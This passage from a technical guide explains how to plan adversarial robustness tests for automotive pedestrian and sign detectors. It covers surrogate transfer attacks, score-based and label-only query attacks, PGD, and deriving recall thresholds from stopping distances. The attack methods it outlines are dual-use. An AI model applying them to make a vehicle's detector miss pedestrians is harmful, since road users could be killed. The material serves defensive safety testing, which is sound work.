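The owner scores zero for knowledge even though the weights are confidential, because she takes them from the device without being told anything confidential. The time and expertise scores already account for the difficulty of extracting the weights. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* likewise rates knowledge as public throughout, since outsiders carried out the attacks it reviews without confidential information. It also rates debug probes, which connect a computer to a chip's test interface, as standard equipment.

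An attack with several steps gets the expertise rating of its hardest step. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates a path as requiring an expert if one step requires an expert and another a proficient person. An owner with no published method to follow needs one specialist to open the hardware and another to design the attack, so her attack gets the table's score for multiple experts.

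The last two rows describe the same attacker and the same car, but feasibility rises from very low to high when somebody publishes an extraction method. This happens because the analyst rates elapsed time against what experts know on the day of the rating. The team therefore has to date the rating and repeat it when such a method appears.

The white-box test is still worth running when leaked weights have a low rating if an outsider working with similar models can hide the same pedestrian. The rating of the easiest path to the harm helps the team decide how urgently to treat the risk. The white-box test estimates how much harm any of these paths could do within the attack budget.

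### Transferring attacks from a surrogate

An attacker without access to the target can develop an attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model whose weights the attacker has. To simulate this, the tester runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, checks that it works there, and submits the altered images to the target without further changes. If the tester looks at the target's results and uses them to adjust the attack, the plan must count each look as a query.

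Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, optimized patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. The table gives mAP on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. The detector's output on clean images counts as 100%, so a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Target | Patch made on the target itself | Strongest transferred patch (source) | Weakest transferred patch (source) |
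|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89% | 0.08% (YOLOv4) | 1.15% (Faster R-CNN) |
| YOLOv3 | 11.98% | 9.42% (YOLOv3-tiny) | 14.83% (YOLOv8) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 2.15% | 4.76% (YOLOv4) | 9.72% (YOLOv5) |
| YOLOv4 | 18.87% | 21.64% (YOLOv3) | 37.16% (YOLOv2) |
| YOLOv5 | 6.19% | 4.99% (YOLOv2) | 10.86% (YOLOv3) |
| YOLOv8 | 7.42% | 12.35% (YOLOv2) | 20.67% (Faster R-CNN) |
| YOLOv9 | 6.95% | 14.83% (Faster R-CNN) | 25.68% (YOLOv8) |
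| Faster R-CNN | 28.40% | 32.21% (YOLOv5) | 44.25% (YOLOv2) |

It is unclear which models were the sources and which were the targets, because the paper's text places the targets in the columns of its results table, while the table's labels place them in the rows. The text is more plausible. If the text is right, YOLOv2 is easy to fool and Faster R-CNN is hard to fool, whichever model the patch came from.

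A tester cannot reliably pick the best surrogate by how similar its architecture is to the target's. For YOLOv9 on INRIA, the patch from YOLOv8 was the weakest of the seven, and the strongest came from Faster R-CNN, which has a different design that first proposes regions and then classifies them. On a second dataset, MS-COCO, the Faster R-CNN patch was the weakest against YOLOv9, leaving an mAP of 16.25%, and the YOLOv2 patch was the strongest, leaving 6.15%.

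The tester should therefore use several surrogates, report the recall for each, and base the result on the lowest. If attacks from three surrogates leave the target with recalls of 76%, 81% and 89%, the average of 82% would pass a threshold of 80%, but an attacker who chose the first surrogate would push recall below it. No study cited here establishes how many surrogates to use. Three from different families are a reasonable minimum, and the tester can add more until the lowest recall stops falling.

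The knowledge table determines which surrogates the tester must include. If the attacker knows the target's architecture, one surrogate should share it, and if the attacker has the training data, one should be trained on it. An attacker who can query the target can also train a surrogate using the target's outputs as labels. NIST cites work that does this, as well as work that attacks an ensemble of models without querying the target. Testers can include such an ensemble as an extra surrogate, since a pattern that fools several models may depend less on the quirks of any one of them.

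Yan and colleagues' paper also shows why a label can't replace the list. They describe their attacker as black-box, with no knowledge of the target's architecture, weights or training data. But when they compare their method with five earlier ones, they use its results for patches made on the target itself, which are white-box results. On YOLOv9, the patch made on the target left 6.95%, while the best patch transferred from another model left 14.83%. A test plan that cited 6.95% as a black-box result would be mislabelling it.

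Attacks can transfer between very different models. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked detectors that combine several camera images into a top-down map. They created the attack on BEVDet4D, a convolutional network, and transferred it to BEVFormer, a transformer that stores information from earlier frames differently. In simulation, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians. These drops are large, but the starting scores were already low, especially for pedestrians. The experiment used only one surrogate, so a better one might have reduced the scores further.

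### Attacking by query

In a query attack, the attacker submits an image to the target itself, reads the output, changes the image and tries again. How well this works depends on whether the output includes confidence scores.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can tell whether a small change helped. Chen and colleagues describe SimBA, an attack that uses scores in this way. It picks a direction at random, such as a single pixel value, and adds or subtracts a small fixed step, whichever lowers the score of the correct class. Then it repeats this with another direction. After T steps of size ε, the L2 norm of the total change is at most ε√T.

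This bound shows why query attacks are slow on large images. After 10,000 steps that each change one value, SimBA has changed fewer than 1% of the values in a 640 by 640 image. With steps of 8/255, the L2 norm of the total change is then at most about 3.1, compared with roughly 35 for an attack that changes every value by 8/255. SimBA can also use wave patterns that alter many pixels together, but then the tester has to check separately that no pixel's change exceeds an L∞ budget.

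Another method is to estimate the gradient. Gao describes the use of finite differences, in which the attacker nudges the input and measures how the loss changes:

∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ (J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. Each value takes two queries, so the full gradient of a 640 by 640 image takes about 2.5 million queries. At 20 frames a second, that would take the attacker 34 hours, whereas a tester who has the weights can compute the gradient with a single backward pass through the network. Practical attacks sample random directions instead, which gives a rougher estimate.

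With label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the model's final answer. The owner of a car that displays the signs it recognizes has this kind of access. If the confidence threshold is 0.3 and a change lowers the model's confidence in a stop sign from 0.9 to 0.35, the car still reports a stop sign and the attacker learns almost nothing. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with an image that already fools the model. It moves that image towards the clean one in random steps, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong.

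The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may submit before the attack must succeed. The tester should calculate it from what the attacker in the plan can do, and show the calculation beside it. An owner with a control unit on a workbench can submit 72,000 images in an hour at 20 frames a second, while a passer-by who watches whether cars brake for an altered sign gets one label-only answer per car. NIST reports that recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but a tester should not adopt that figure for a detector, because the attack must remove every box that would count as finding the object.

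For each object, the tester should record how many queries the attack needed to first succeed, then plot the share of objects hidden against the number of queries. Suppose the detector finds 950 pedestrians on clean images, and the attack hides 19 of them within 100 queries, 95 within 1,000, 285 within 10,000 and 294 within 50,000. The success rates are 2%, 10%, 30% and 31%. The curve is nearly flat after 10,000 queries, so a larger budget would probably not help this attack much. If the tester had stopped at 1,000 queries, the 10% success rate would have depended more on the budget than on the detector. The average number of queries per successful attack would not show that the budget was too small, because it leaves out the pedestrians the attack never hid.

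A flat curve can also mean that the attack is stuck. When Chen and colleagues retrained a sign detector on noisy images using contrastive learning, its recall was slightly higher under the SimBA attack (99.05%) than on clean images (97.53%). A tester can't judge robustness from such a run until they have shown that the same attack can succeed on some target, such as an undefended detector.

### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

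People who favour white-box tests argue that manufacturers cannot keep a model secret for the life of a car. Every car with the same software build contains the same weights, so one successful extraction exposes the model in all of them. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the whole system except the key, and they can change a key that leaks. A detector has no such key, and replacing its weights means training, testing and perhaps approving a new model. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reviews attacks that outsiders carried out with public knowledge, which supports the worry that sealed vehicle computers can be opened. The review does not show that an attacker can extract a working detector, which also requires finding the model in memory, decrypting it if necessary, and rebuilding it in a form that allows gradient calculations.

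Critics say that white-box tests simulate an attacker who will rarely exist. They can cite NIST, which says that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions" and calls black-box attacks the most practical. NIST also describes attacks on a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. These attackers did not need the model's gradients, and neither did a man who used wigs to get past a face recognition service.

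These cases are a good reason to add simple attacks to the plan. They are weaker evidence against white-box tests, because online fraudsters can easily retry after a failure and have little reason to learn more about the model. Someone who wants a particular car to fail to detect a particular pedestrian may get only one attempt and would have more reason to prepare. The cases also include only attacks that somebody noticed and analyzed.

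A bigger problem with the sealed-computer argument is that the attacker may not have to open the computer. The results of Yan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much keeping the weights secret helps. Against YOLOv9 on INRIA, the most effective patch made on a surrogate model reduced mAP to 14.83%, compared with 6.95% for a patch made on YOLOv9 itself. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 32.21% and 28.40%. Secrecy helped in both cases, but neither detector would have been much use under the transferred attack. For three of the eight detectors, secrecy gave no advantage. These figures assume the attacker picks the best surrogate, which a real attacker would have to do without seeing these results.

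A white-box figure overstates the harm that most attackers could do, so a supplier with a well-protected control unit may reasonably want credit for that protection. The credit belongs in the feasibility rating, where the assessor can see the assumption that the protection holds and revise it if somebody extracts the model. If the supplier weakens the attack instead, the assumption is hidden in the recall figure, which will be wrong if the weights leak.

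The other argument for white-box testing is that it approximates the worst case. In principle this follows from the definitions. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including building surrogates and submitting queries, and can use the gradients as well. For the same budget and the same objects, the lowest recall a white-box attacker can achieve is therefore never higher than the lowest recall a black-box attacker can achieve:

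min recall (white-box) ≤ min recall (black-box)

With the same budget, the best possible white-box attack lowers recall at least as much as the best possible black-box attack, but a tester runs particular attacks for a limited time. If a black-box attack leaves lower recall than the white-box attack, the white-box test is faulty. It may have used too few steps or a loss function that does not match what counts as a miss, or the defence may have masked the gradient, hiding it without making the model robust. The tester should also check that both attacks had the same budget.

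Chen and colleagues found that their stop-sign detector had a recall of 89.34% under Auto-PGD, a white-box attack that adjusts its own step size, but only 63% under random noise, which requires no knowledge of the model. They write that Auto-PGD's effectiveness "appears limited in this context", but a tester should not accept that as a finding about the detector. In the same study, Auto-PGD was by far the stronger attack on a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead, causing an average error of 34.45 metres at close range, against 0.30 metres for noise. Since the attack worked on that model, the likely explanations are how the team connected it to the sign detector or a larger budget for the noise. Testing with Auto-PGD alone would have given 89% as the worst-case recall and come close to passing a detector that misses more than a third of the signs in random noise.

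The transferred patches that beat the same-model patches in Yan and colleagues' results are a milder case. The largest gap on INRIA was about 2.6 percentage points, for YOLOv3. A patch has to work on many different pedestrians, so the optimization may have found a good pattern but not the best one. The figure for the patch made on the target is still not the worst case, and reporting it as the worst case overstates the detector's robustness.

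The tester can reduce this problem by adding the black-box attacks to the white-box test. When each image is attacked separately, the tester runs the gradient attack, the transferred attacks and the query attack on every object and counts the object as missed if any of them hides it. This is fair for a white-box attacker, who can try all the attacks on a private copy of the model and use the one that works. For an attacker who relies on transfer and has to choose one attack without seeing the target's output, the tester should instead calculate recall separately for each surrogate and take the lowest. A printed patch that must hide many pedestrians also needs its own recall figure, because the attacker cannot swap it for each passing car.

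Testers outside the company often cannot get the weights. Xie and colleagues note that many commercial driving systems use proprietary models or closed software, which makes it hard to design or test defences. The supplier can still run the gradient attacks on its own premises while the assessor watches, or provide an interface that returns gradients without revealing the weights. If it refuses both, the assessor can use only transfer and query attacks, and must state in the narrower claim which surrogates and how many queries the test used.

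## Setting and justifying the recall threshold

The example plan requires at least 80% recall under attack, but that figure is invented. A real plan needs a threshold that the team can derive before running any attacks. The team starts with the harm that a wrong output could cause, works out how far away the car must detect a pedestrian to stop in time, and counts the camera frames available before that point. Most of this is physics, but someone must openly decide how many pedestrians the detector may still miss, because that is a judgment about risk.

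### From the hazard to the last useful detection

A pedestrian detector can cause harm by missing a person, in which case the car may not brake, or by reporting a person who is not there, in which case the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, rate both hazards for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They consider a missed pedestrian more severe, although the driver can still brake. They rate braking for a false detection, which they call ghost braking, as somewhat less severe, but it can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. The plan therefore needs a lower limit on recall and an upper limit on false alarms.

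The limit on recall depends on the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to slow and another 12.1 metres while braking, or about 19 metres. If the car is closer than that when the tracker confirms the pedestrian, it cannot stop in time, though braking can still reduce the injury. With confirmation at 15 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, and with confirmation at less than 7 metres, it hits her at the full 50 km/h.

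Even a perfect detector cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian who appears too close to the car. In one of SMIRK's simulated scenarios, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The detector reported her in the first possible frame, but the car still hit her at 15.99 m/s. By the formula above, the car would have needed 24 metres to stop.

The 19-metre stopping distance is optimistic. Braking at 8 m/s² takes a friction coefficient of about 0.82, but *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt. It also cites average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles tested in California. In its example, a car approaching a stop sign at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. The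 example plan covers light rain, so it cannot assume dry asphalt. If rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 50 km/h grows from 19 metres to 31.

### How many frames the car has

The tracker has to confirm the pedestrian before the car reaches the last useful point. Apollo's tracker, for instance, opens a track after four consecutive detections. At 20 frames a second that takes 0.2 seconds, and the car covers another 2.8 metres in that time, so the detector has to start detecting the pedestrian from at least about 22 metres away. If she is visible earlier, the detector has more chances to produce four consecutive detections.

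The table gives the probability that it succeeds before the car is 19 metres away, assuming that the detector has the same probability of finding her in each frame, whether or not it found her in earlier frames.

| Pedestrian first visible at | Whole frames left | 80% recall | 93% recall | 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 m | 15 | 94.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
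| 25 m | 8 | 73.7% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| 22 m | 4 | 41.0% | 74.8% | 88.5% |

The invented 80% threshold would be more than enough for someone in plain view from 40 metres away. But the system would fail to confirm a track in time for more than a quarter of people who step out from behind a parked van at 25 metres. To confirm 99% of them, the detector needs a recall of about 97% per frame. Processing only ten frames a second would halve the number of frames in every row, so a software update that slows the detector can make an old threshold too low.

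These numbers are a reason to set a separate threshold for each distance band, with the strictest just beyond the stopping distance. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about benchmarks, that missing a pedestrian in a distant crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car. Researchers most often score detectors on a subset of pedestrians selected by their height in the image and how much of them is visible, which can leave out people in particular danger.

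The bands also have to match the speeds in the operational design domain. A detection at 6 metres comes too late to be useful at 50 km/h, but at 20 km/h the car can stop in under 5 metres, so the plan cannot drop the nearest band.

### The SMIRK requirements

SMIRK is one of the few projects to have published a complete set of requirements for a pedestrian detector, along with the reasons for them and the test results. Its radar detects objects that the car would hit in less than four seconds. When it finds one, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that do not resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few plausibility rules, the car brakes at full power. The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no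 more than one pedestrian.

The table shows the four requirements that concern detection, and the results on the verification data, which the developers had not used in training.

| Requirement | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
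| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Two further requirements say that the system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

The last row of the table contains a discrepancy that an assessor should catch. The written requirement is that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. Borg and colleagues measured 2.3% bad sequences and compared this with a limit of 3% instead of 1%. They report the requirement as met, although 2.3% exceeds the 1% it allows.

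The 94.4% "accuracy" is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images, including several thousand that show a cube or a pyramid and no person. Dividing the same detections by the number of pedestrians gives a recall of 98%. SMIRK's 93% limit on accuracy corresponds to a recall of almost 97% on this dataset, so a 93% recall threshold would be a weaker requirement.

Borg and colleagues say where their numbers came from. They adapted the set from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). The 93% comes from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's guide to assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, and the team checked in its own tests that the figure suited SMIRK. An earlier paper inspired the limits on misses and false positives. The four-second rule comes from the design of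 an older braking system, and the team compared it with braking distances at several speeds. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre limit.

So the distances have a physical basis, but the percentages started out as an illustration, much like the 90% in the BSI audit. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives a far higher figure, a detection rate of over 99%, as a usual safety expectation and adds that current networks do not meet it.

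The SMIRK team did not intend any of its numbers to apply under attack. It gave security a low priority because it followed the SOTIF standard, which excludes deliberate attacks. A supplier who cites SMIRK to justify 93% recall under attack is using a threshold set for a simulated country road with no attacker.

### When the same person is missed in every frame

The accuracy requirement and the five-frame rule do not quite fit together, as a short calculation shows. If the detector finds a pedestrian in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of at most one miss in five frames is

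p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

For p = 0.93 this is 95.8%, well below the 99% in the rule. To reach 99%, the detector needs a recall of about 97%. With the looser limit of 3% bad sequences, a recall of about 94% would be enough. The 25-metre row of the earlier table has the same values because the expression is the same as the one for four hits in a row within eight frames.

Misses are rarely independent, even without an attacker. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK missed 2.0% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of the five-frame sequences would have contained more than one. The measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high.

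The test results by type of pedestrian explain much of this. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses to those of YOLOv5, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 concerned the construction worker, who was the only adult man in the verification data and did not appear in the training data. The network had evidently learned to treat him as something other than a pedestrian, so it kept rejecting him.

An attacker can make the misses cluster completely on one person, because a pattern printed on a jacket is there in every frame. Recall per frame does not show this. Suppose two detectors both have a recall of 80% under attack. The first misses each pedestrian in a fifth of the frames and, by the earlier table, still confirms 99.8% of those visible from 40 metres. The second detects four people out of five in every frame and never detects the fifth, so one person in five gets no track.

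An attack could be even easier because SMIRK ignores an object for the rest of the scenario once its anomaly detector has rejected it. An attacker who made a pedestrian look unusual in a single frame could therefore make the system ignore her in all later frames. This would work only if she was at least 10 metres away, because the anomaly detector does not run at closer range. Nobody tested this attack, because security was out of scope.

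A plan should therefore set its main threshold on approaches instead of frames. The testers replay or simulate the car driving towards a pedestrian, attack the whole sequence, and measure the share of approaches in which the tracker confirms her before the last useful point. For the example plan, the threshold field could read: "Under attack, four consecutive detections before the car is 19 metres away, in at least 99% of approaches at 50 km/h on a dry road." A second line would give the distance for rain. Recall per frame is still worth reporting because it shows where in the approach the detector fails.

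If the team has only unrelated still images, it cannot measure this and has to assume that a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one image would stay hidden throughout the approach. A target of 99% of pedestrians then becomes a threshold of 99% recall. The outcome could be worse than this assumption implies, because two well-placed misses in eight frames are enough to prevent four hits in a row. An attacker with perfect timing could stop the tracker in 4% of the eight-frame approaches while the detector still found the pedestrian in 99% of all frames.

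### Four ways to justify the number

Suppliers can justify a threshold for recall under attack in at least four ways, and the choice can determine whether a detector passes. Suppose a detector has a recall of 98% on clean images and 84% under attack. The attack needs leaked weights, so the risk assessment rates its feasibility as low. The thresholds below are invented.

| Justification | Threshold | Verdict at 84% |
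|---|---|---|
| The safety requirement, unchanged | 97% | Fail |
| A retained share of clean recall | 85% of 98%, or 83.3% | Pass |
| The feasibility of the attack | 80% for attacks rated low | Pass |
| Comparison with a baseline | More than the previous build's 70% | Pass |

The reason to keep the safety requirement under attack is that a pedestrian is hurt just as badly whether rain or a sticker caused the miss, and the car needs the same distance to stop. But the requirement may already have been weak, for example if the number came from a worked example, and the team that wrote it probably assumed that misses would be scattered. Current detectors may also be unable to meet it at any serious attack budget. The team will then be tempted to shrink the budget until the detector passes. It could truthfully report that the detector meets the full safety requirement under attack, so an assessor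 has to read the threshold and the budget together.

The share of clean recall that a detector retains under attack is in effect one minus the attack success rate, so a threshold on it favours detectors with low clean recall. If the rule is to retain 90%, a detector that falls from 99% to 87% fails, while one that falls from 60% to 55% passes. Retraining often lowers clean recall, which makes this test easier to pass.

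Letting the threshold depend on an attack's feasibility fits how ISO/SAE 21434 treats risk, because a manufacturer may accept more damage from an attack that hardly anyone can carry out. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) propose a similar idea in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, which is to judge a protection by how hard it is for an adversary to get around it.

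They tried this on a system that compares the outputs of two object detectors with a map of known stop signs and alerts the driver if they do not match. A search program varied the strength of a pattern printed on a stop sign, the sign's height and its angles to find a combination that would cause unsafe behaviour without an alert. It found none in 150 attempts of about an hour each.

That result gives some idea of how difficult the attack is, but only for this search method and this number of attempts. A better method might succeed on the tenth attempt. The attack also becomes almost trivial once someone publishes a working pattern, because others only have to print it. The team therefore has to raise a threshold of this kind whenever it raises the feasibility rating, so a build that passed at 80% in March may fail in June even though neither the detector nor the attack has changed.

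The rating must also count only once, so a supplier that has already weakened the attack because the weights are hard to obtain cannot lower the threshold for the same reason.

Comparison with a baseline is the easiest criterion to defend, because nobody can object to an improvement, but it can hide poor performance. A detector whose recall under attack rises from 20% to 40% still misses most people. The improvement may also appear only because the attack suits the old build better than the new one. Molina-Markham and colleagues call comparison necessary but not sufficient, since one protection can beat another on a fixed set of tests and still be easier to defeat with new ones. In their experiment, the stop-sign protection and a dummy that never raised an alert scored about the same on some of the altered signs, so a tester who used only those signs would have found no difference between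 them.

A defensible plan would keep the safety requirement for every attack with high or medium feasibility. For attacks rated low or very low, it could allow a lower threshold if a named person accepts the remaining risk in writing. The retained share and the baseline can serve as extra conditions, such as requiring a new build to do no worse than the last one, but meeting either condition alone should not be enough to pass.

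### Attacks have no natural frequency

Functional safety engineers may look for a fifth justification, the expected number of accidents. This works for natural hazards. If heavy rain makes up 3% of driving time and the detector misses more people in rain, the team can multiply that share by the increase in misses and compare the result with an acceptable accident rate. A supplier might apply the same reasoning to attacks and argue that, because only one car in a million will ever encounter an adversarial patch, even a recall of 50% would barely affect the accident rate.

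The one-in-a-million figure has no basis. People are more likely to attack a detector if attacks work, whereas the frequency of rain does not depend on how well the detector copes with it. An estimate based on past incidents is therefore lowest before anyone has found the weakness and can be far too low a week later. Molina-Markham and colleagues point out that adversaries act strategically and not by chance, so an effective attack stops being a rare corner case as soon as somebody discovers it. Exposure is also very uneven. A patch at a busy junction may be one object among millions of road signs, but every car that passes through encounters it.

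The team can reason about attack feasibility instead, because a feasibility rating does not include an estimate of how many people will attempt the attack. Multiplying that rating by a miss rate does not produce an accident rate, and reviewers should send back a plan that presents the product as one.

### False alarms and the operating point

Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall on both clean and attacked images. Suppose that at a confidence threshold of 0.45 a detector finds 84% of the attacked pedestrians and produces one false positive per 1,000 images. At 0.15, it finds 97% and produces 40 false positives per 1,000 images. The second setting passes a 97% recall threshold, but the added false positives make the car brake for shadows. The plan therefore has to fix the confidence threshold in advance and use the same value for the clean images, the attacked images and the false-positive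 count. If the team changes it later, they have to repeat all three measurements.

SMIRK's team first picked a confidence threshold, 0.448, that would keep the detector under the false-positive cap on the development data with some margin, and then measured recall at that threshold. On the verification data, which included shapes the detector had not been trained on, YOLOv5 alone produced twice as many false positives as the cap allowed. The anomaly detector brought the rate back down, but it also caused the system to miss the construction worker. The cap has to hold on the test data, and the team has to measure recall with every filter in place.

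The size of the cap depends on how often the car runs the detector. SMIRK runs it only when the radar detects an object on a collision course, so one false positive in 1,000 images may be tolerable. At the same rate, a detector that analyzes 20 images a second without a radar trigger would produce 72 false positives an hour. The tracker would discard most of them if they were isolated, but several in a row could make the car brake. As with misses, the relevant measure for ghost braking is confirmed false tracks per hour of driving.

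The plan also needs to define a false positive. About half of YOLOv5's false positives on SMIRK's verification data were children whose predicted box overlapped too little with the true one. Borg and colleagues point out that braking would have been correct in those cases. A plan can count such boxes separately, so that the cap on ghost braking covers only boxes with no pedestrian in them.

The cap must also apply to attacked images. An attack meant to hide people may cause false detections elsewhere in the image, and a defence that makes the detector more sensitive may react to them. If the risk assessment includes an attacker who wants cars to brake for no reason, the plan needs a separate test with an attack that makes the detector report objects that aren't there.

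### Good perception scores and bad driving

The derivation so far assumes that the car will behave safely if the tracker confirms the pedestrian in time. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for cases in which a car crashes although its perception looks excellent. They inserted errors directly into the detector's output, rather than altering its input, in five simulated scenarios with two different planners. Their program first hid a vehicle completely for long enough to cause a collision. It then restored as many detections as it could and added small errors in position and direction, while checking that the car still crashed.

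In the left-turn scenario, one missed detection against 383 correct ones, combined with position errors that averaged 12 centimetres, was enough to cause a crash. Overtaking took two misses against 339 detections, and a right turn took six against 807. Recall was above 99% in all three. Following another car in the same lane was harder to disrupt and took 63 misses against 410 detections. The search maximized a score that combined a standard detection score with a penalty for long gaps. Most of the crashes scored higher on it than 99% of the scenes in which the researchers had measured a real detector.

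Sadeghi and colleagues had first tuned the system so that it survived 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario without a collision. The crashes also depended on precise combinations of errors, and most of the crashes soon disappeared when the researchers added random changes to those errors. Chance alone would thus seldom produce such combinations, but it is unclear whether an attacker could. An attacker with a printed patch would have to control in which frame the detector misses the car and by how many centimetres it misplaces the car in the others, and the study did not attempt this.

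In the stop-sign experiment by Wang and colleagues, patterns from earlier papers fooled the detector but not the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite this as evidence that a successful attack on a model need not make the vehicle fail. They also repeat an older complaint that nothing links safety requirements for the whole system to performance guarantees for its components. Their search for attacks tested at the vehicle level returned 9,748 papers, of which they kept 21, so there is little evidence for building that link.

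In a component test, no recall threshold short of 100% can guarantee safe driving, and a detector below the threshold will not always cause a crash. The threshold is valid only for the assumed speed, delay, braking, frame rate and tracker's rule for opening a track. The plan should list these assumptions next to the threshold, so that anyone who changes the tracker knows the threshold has to change too.

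The recall threshold also needs to be paired with a limit on position error under attack. SMIRK's limit, for example, is 50 centimetres, but in four of the five scenarios that Sadeghi and colleagues tested, crashes occurred with average errors of at most 21 centimetres. The planner team should therefore supply the figure, after finding out how large an error the planner can tolerate.

The team can check the assumptions by feeding the detections it measured under attack into a simulation with the real tracker and planner. SMIRK's tests included this step for ordinary driving. In all 25 scenarios the detector reported the pedestrian at the first opportunity, and the car avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started too close for the brakes to stop the car in time.

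### A common number for everyone?

Owotogbe and colleagues list differing acceptance criteria among the reasons why robustness results are hard to compare. They recommend standardized metrics where these exist, and practical guidance on choosing thresholds. A common recall threshold would go further. Small suppliers would not have to derive their own, which they may lack the staff to do, and no supplier could argue for a lower threshold to meet a launch date. An approval authority could also check the threshold without having to understand each manufacturer's tracker.

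The same recall can be safe in one vehicle and dangerous in another. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h can stop in 8.5 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, its detector has 39 frames to find her. Assuming independent misses, a detector with 80% recall would confirm her in more than 99.9% of cases. At 50 km/h, the same recall would confirm her in 74% of cases. A single threshold for both vehicles would either make the shuttle's maker spend money on robustness it does not need or be dangerously low for the faster car. Vassilev and colleagues say that their own confidence limit for stop signs is not a universal safety benchmark, and point out that an indoor warehouse robot could manage with a lower one.

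A common threshold would also need a common attack, because 90% recall is easy to reach against a weak one. But suppliers would then train their detectors against exactly that attack. Molina-Markham and colleagues argue that a test has to try to defeat the particular protection being tested, which a fixed set of test images cannot do. Official numbers are also hard to change. The 93% in SMIRK began as an example in a guide and became a requirement in a published safety case after a single reuse.

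Most of these objections concern recall per frame and apply less to a common target set per approach, such as confirming 99% of pedestrians before the last useful point under a stated class of attack. Each manufacturer would calculate the per-frame recall it needs from its own speeds, brakes and tracker, and an assessor could check the arithmetic. Somebody would still have to decide that failing to confirm one pedestrian in a hundred in time is acceptable, and a public authority is better placed to decide that than the supplier whose detector is under test.

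## Running white-box attacks and checking that they are strong enough

The recall threshold is meant to hold for the worst input an attacker can produce within the budget. Testers can't try every such input, so they search for a bad one and measure recall on what they find. A poor search makes a fragile detector look robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) observes that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence, largely because security evaluations are hard to do well. A supplier has even less reason than a researcher to notice a weak attack, because the detector passes when the attack fails.

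### The PGD update

PGD repeats the single step of FGSM many times and corrects the image after each step:

x₀ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn at random between −ε and ε

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, while x, θ and y have the same meaning as in the FGSM formula. The loss J is the quantity that the attack increases. (The general method is called descent because its usual purpose is to make a loss smaller.)

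The step size α sets how far each pixel value moves in one step. A budget of 8 levels lets each value move up to 8 levels either way, a range of 16. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on classifiers, generates its training attacks with ten steps of 2 levels, which add up to 20 levels, enough to cross the range once. Ten steps of half a level add up to only 5 levels, too few to get from the clean value to the edge of the range. Very large steps are also a problem because they jump past the places where the slope changes direction.

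The projection Π brings the image back within the budget after each step. If a red value was 120 in the clean image and a step takes it to 129, the projection sets it to 128. It also keeps every value between 0 and 255. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

The random start u matters because the slope at the clean image can be flat or misleading. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), whose DetecBench half covers 61 object detectors, compares PGD with the basic iterative method, which is the same attack without the random start. The basic iterative method needs many steps and may still end up close to the clean image.

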